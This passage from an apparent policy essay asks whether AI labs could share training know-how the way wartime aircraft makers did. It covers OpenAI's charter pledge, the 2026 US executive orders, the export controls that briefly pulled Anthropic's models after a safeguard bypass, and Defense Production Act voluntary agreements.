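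It is unclear whether the pledge still stands. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) dates the charter to April 2018. *November Update*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, says the pledge survived the restructuring with the rest of the charter. But in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* found no mention in them of stepping aside or sharing progress. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the charter. Even if the pledge still stands, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and safety-conscious enough to qualify for help.

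OpenAI has shared technology with Microsoft under contract. Willison traces the history of a clause under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to that technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause appeared to end in April 2026. Microsoft was a major investor and paid for its access, so the arrangement was more like Boeing's licence to Douglas for the B-17 than like the West Coast council.

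Under the third proposal, the labs would remain separate and the government would help them cooperate against foreign rivals. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the government to working with AI companies and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It also set up a clearinghouse where the companies and the government can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order does not call for labs to exchange training methods.

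### The case against pooling

Pooling could speed up AI development more than it sped up aircraft production, because savings in computing power multiply. Suppose three labs each find a different way to halve the computing power needed for a training run. If the methods work together, a lab with all three needs only an eighth as much. In practice the gain would be smaller, since labs often discover the same method independently. A lab would probably use the savings to train a more capable model, and its safety team would have no more time to test it.

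Supporters of a single project reply that it would have no domestic rival to race and could slow down when necessary. Whether it could slow down depends on how other countries react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would push China to race harder or to sabotage it.

A single project would also concentrate power, because the people who ran it would face no competitor with a similar model. This is Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's main objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The objection is much weaker against an exchange like the West Coast council, which left its members free to compete.

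Security is a worse problem for an exchange, because every member holds everyone's secrets. Suppose six labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious theft in a given year. A successful thief gets only one lab's secrets if the labs keep their know-how separate. If all six hold the whole pool, the chance that someone steals everything that year is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). A national project on one guarded site would avoid this added risk, though a single spy there could still take everything. Aschenbrenner made security one of his main arguments for such a project.

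The last objection is that required sharing would discourage labs from investing in research. A lab pays for many failed experiments to find one method that works. If labs had to give these methods to their rivals, each would do better to wait for the others to pay for the experiments. The aircraft companies faced less of this problem because the government repaid most of their costs.

### How Washington put pressure on the labs in 2026

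In February 2026 the US government tried to change a lab's behaviour quickly without passing a law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to let the military use its AI without restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut ties with it, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs.

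On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on their hacking ability. The order required protection for the labs' intellectual property and disclaimed any power to license models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless warned that companies might come to feel obliged to join, and that joining carried competitive risks.

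Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to withdraw the models from everyone to comply.

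The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only minor capabilities and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

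Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and help develop a common security standard for the industry.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order, but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. The Center is left-leaning, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that labs now needed approval in practice. The government completed its framework in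 August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

An essay in the Harvard Law Review gives reasons to doubt that export-control law fits AI models. One is that the administration had itself repealed the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, raised similar doubts and warned that labs would now have to keep guessing what officials might try next. But Anthropic complied on the day it received the directive, so the controls worked despite their weak legal basis.

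Officials asked labs for access and delay, neither of which required teaching a rival how to train a model. They could easily see whether a lab had complied. It would be much harder to tell whether a lab had handed over a complete training recipe or left out the one setting that made it work.

The episode may even have made labs more cautious about sharing. A report by one company's researchers led the government to force another company's product off the market, so a lab may hesitate to let outsiders look for flaws in its models.

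### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would give labs the clearest legal protection for pooling know-how. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes several separate powers in the 1950 act. The President can make companies put federal contracts first, and can offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. He can also demand information from companies, which face a fine of up to $10,000 if they refuse. But the government generally has to keep that information confidential, so it could not simply pass one lab's training recipe to another.

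Section 708 of the Act covers voluntary agreements between companies. The process has several steps:

1. The President, or an official he has authorised, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials consult the industry and draw up an agreement at meetings that the government chairs.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
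4. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defence if someone sues or prosecutes them under antitrust law.

This defence is weaker than the wartime certificates of June 1942, and the government has a larger role than it had in the West Coast council.

Section 708 is one of the few provisions of the Defense Production Act with no expiry date, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the rest of the Act would have lapsed on 30 September 2026, but a temporary funding bill extended it, according to American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed the bill in early September. Unless Congress acts again, the power to put federal contracts first will expire on 11 December 2026, but the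 power to approve voluntary agreements under Section 708 will remain.

A House bill would extend the expiring powers to 2031, limit the priority power to declared emergencies, and create a subcommittee to study technologies such as AI. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by August.

On 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, Trump invoked section 708 for munitions makers. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026) cites limited capacity and fragile supply chains. *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists rocket motors and guidance systems among the worst shortages. A Pentagon official quoted by ExecutiveGov called the power "a way for us to communicate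 and leverage industry".

Munitions makers sell mainly to governments and have more orders than they can fill, so they resemble the aircraft companies of 1942 far more than AI labs do. In October Trump also used the Defense Production Act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). There is no sign of a voluntary agreement for AI training methods. Such an agreement would reduce the labs' legal risk, but it would not give them a commercial reason to share.

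### Would the aircraft companies' conditions hold?

Advocates of a national AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, and none of the proposals described here appears to rely on the aircraft councils. The comparison between the councils and AI labs is therefore an untested inference from the wartime record.

The aircraft companies had more orders than they could fill, so they lost little business by teaching a rival. AI labs are partly in this position because they are short of computing power. If Anthropic and OpenAI both had to turn customers away, and Anthropic shared a method that let OpenAI serve more people, OpenAI would mostly gain customers who had been turned away, and Anthropic would lose few.

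But labs also compete on quality. Customers can quickly switch to a better model, and the lab with the best one can raise its prices or reserve its chips for the customers who pay most. Labs also bid against one another for scarce chips, so a rival that earns more from a shared method can buy more of them. Wartime wage controls made it harder for aircraft companies to outbid one another for workers.

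Labs could share computing power in an emergency without sharing know-how, much as Douglas let Consolidated use a press at night. But that press was idle, and a lab that is short of chips has reason to run them around the clock.

The aircraft companies wanted better methods because they could not hire enough people to meet their schedules. AI labs have at least as strong a motive. A method that halves the computing power needed for training is as useful as doubling the number of training chips, and a lab may not be able to buy that many. Demand for capability know-how is therefore much stronger than demand for safety know-how.

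Labs could often pass on know-how fairly easily. An engineer can describe a training method in a few pages, and a good team at another lab might have found it within a year anyway. Research judgement would take much longer to teach, and the researchers who have it are the people a lab can least spare.

The aircraft companies could exchange factory methods and still keep their next designs secret. AI labs would find it hard to separate the two in this way, because the method that improves today's model is usually the starting point for the next one. A lab that held back everything important for future competition would have little left to share. It could offer older know-how, such as methods it stopped using a year earlier, but much of that would already have leaked.

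Members of the West Coast council were less inclined to take without giving because they expected to deal with one another again. The same few AI labs would also deal with one another repeatedly, but some people at these labs think that the first to build AGI may gain a lasting lead. A lab that believed it was about to gain that lead would no longer need its rivals' help and have little reason to keep sharing. The aircraft companies' promise to share also covered only the war, after which each could keep new discoveries to itself, and the labs have no comparable end date.

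The labs also face no cap on profits. Anthropic charged $50 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that Fable 5 produced. If a new method cut the cost of producing that amount by $5, Anthropic could keep the $5 or lower its price to win customers. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government would have received the saving.

Investors give AI labs more reason to keep their know-how secret, because a company that wants to sell shares at a high price needs to persuade buyers that it can do things its rivals can't. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings by June 2026, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, a ‘Mythos-Class’ Model* (2026).

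Two of these differences seem decisive. A lab can keep the money it makes from a better method, and it would have to share the same know-how it needs for its next product. The others matter less. For example, labs would probably accept an arrangement with no end date if they could share the equivalent of factory methods without revealing future models, and if someone else received the savings.

### What a government could change by contract

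The government could recreate some wartime conditions for a limited project. It could hire several labs to build one model together, perhaps to defend military networks, and pay their costs plus a fixed fee. The contract could set an end date and bar the labs from using one another's methods for anything else. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act could provide antitrust protection.

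The government would have to pay labs a large fee to share their methods. Suppose two labs each have a method that saves any lab using it $200 million a year and brings in another $500 million a year if only one lab has it. Each lab earns $700 million a year if both keep their methods secret, but only $400 million if they swap. The government would have to pay each lab more than $300 million a year to make the swap worthwhile. If a lab could secretly hold back its method and still be paid, no fee would be enough, because it would always earn $500 million more by holding back.

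The government was the aircraft companies' main customer in 1942, but it cannot become the AI labs' main customer merely by signing a contract. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Defense Production Act in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the largest items the service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even if Congress diverted much of that money to AI, the labs would still have millions of other customers, and competition for them makes secrecy profitable.

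A limit on use would be as hard to enforce as Douglas's limit on its wing data, because researchers would take what they had learned back to their own labs. A lab that expected this would be tempted to send its second-best people and use methods its rivals already knew.
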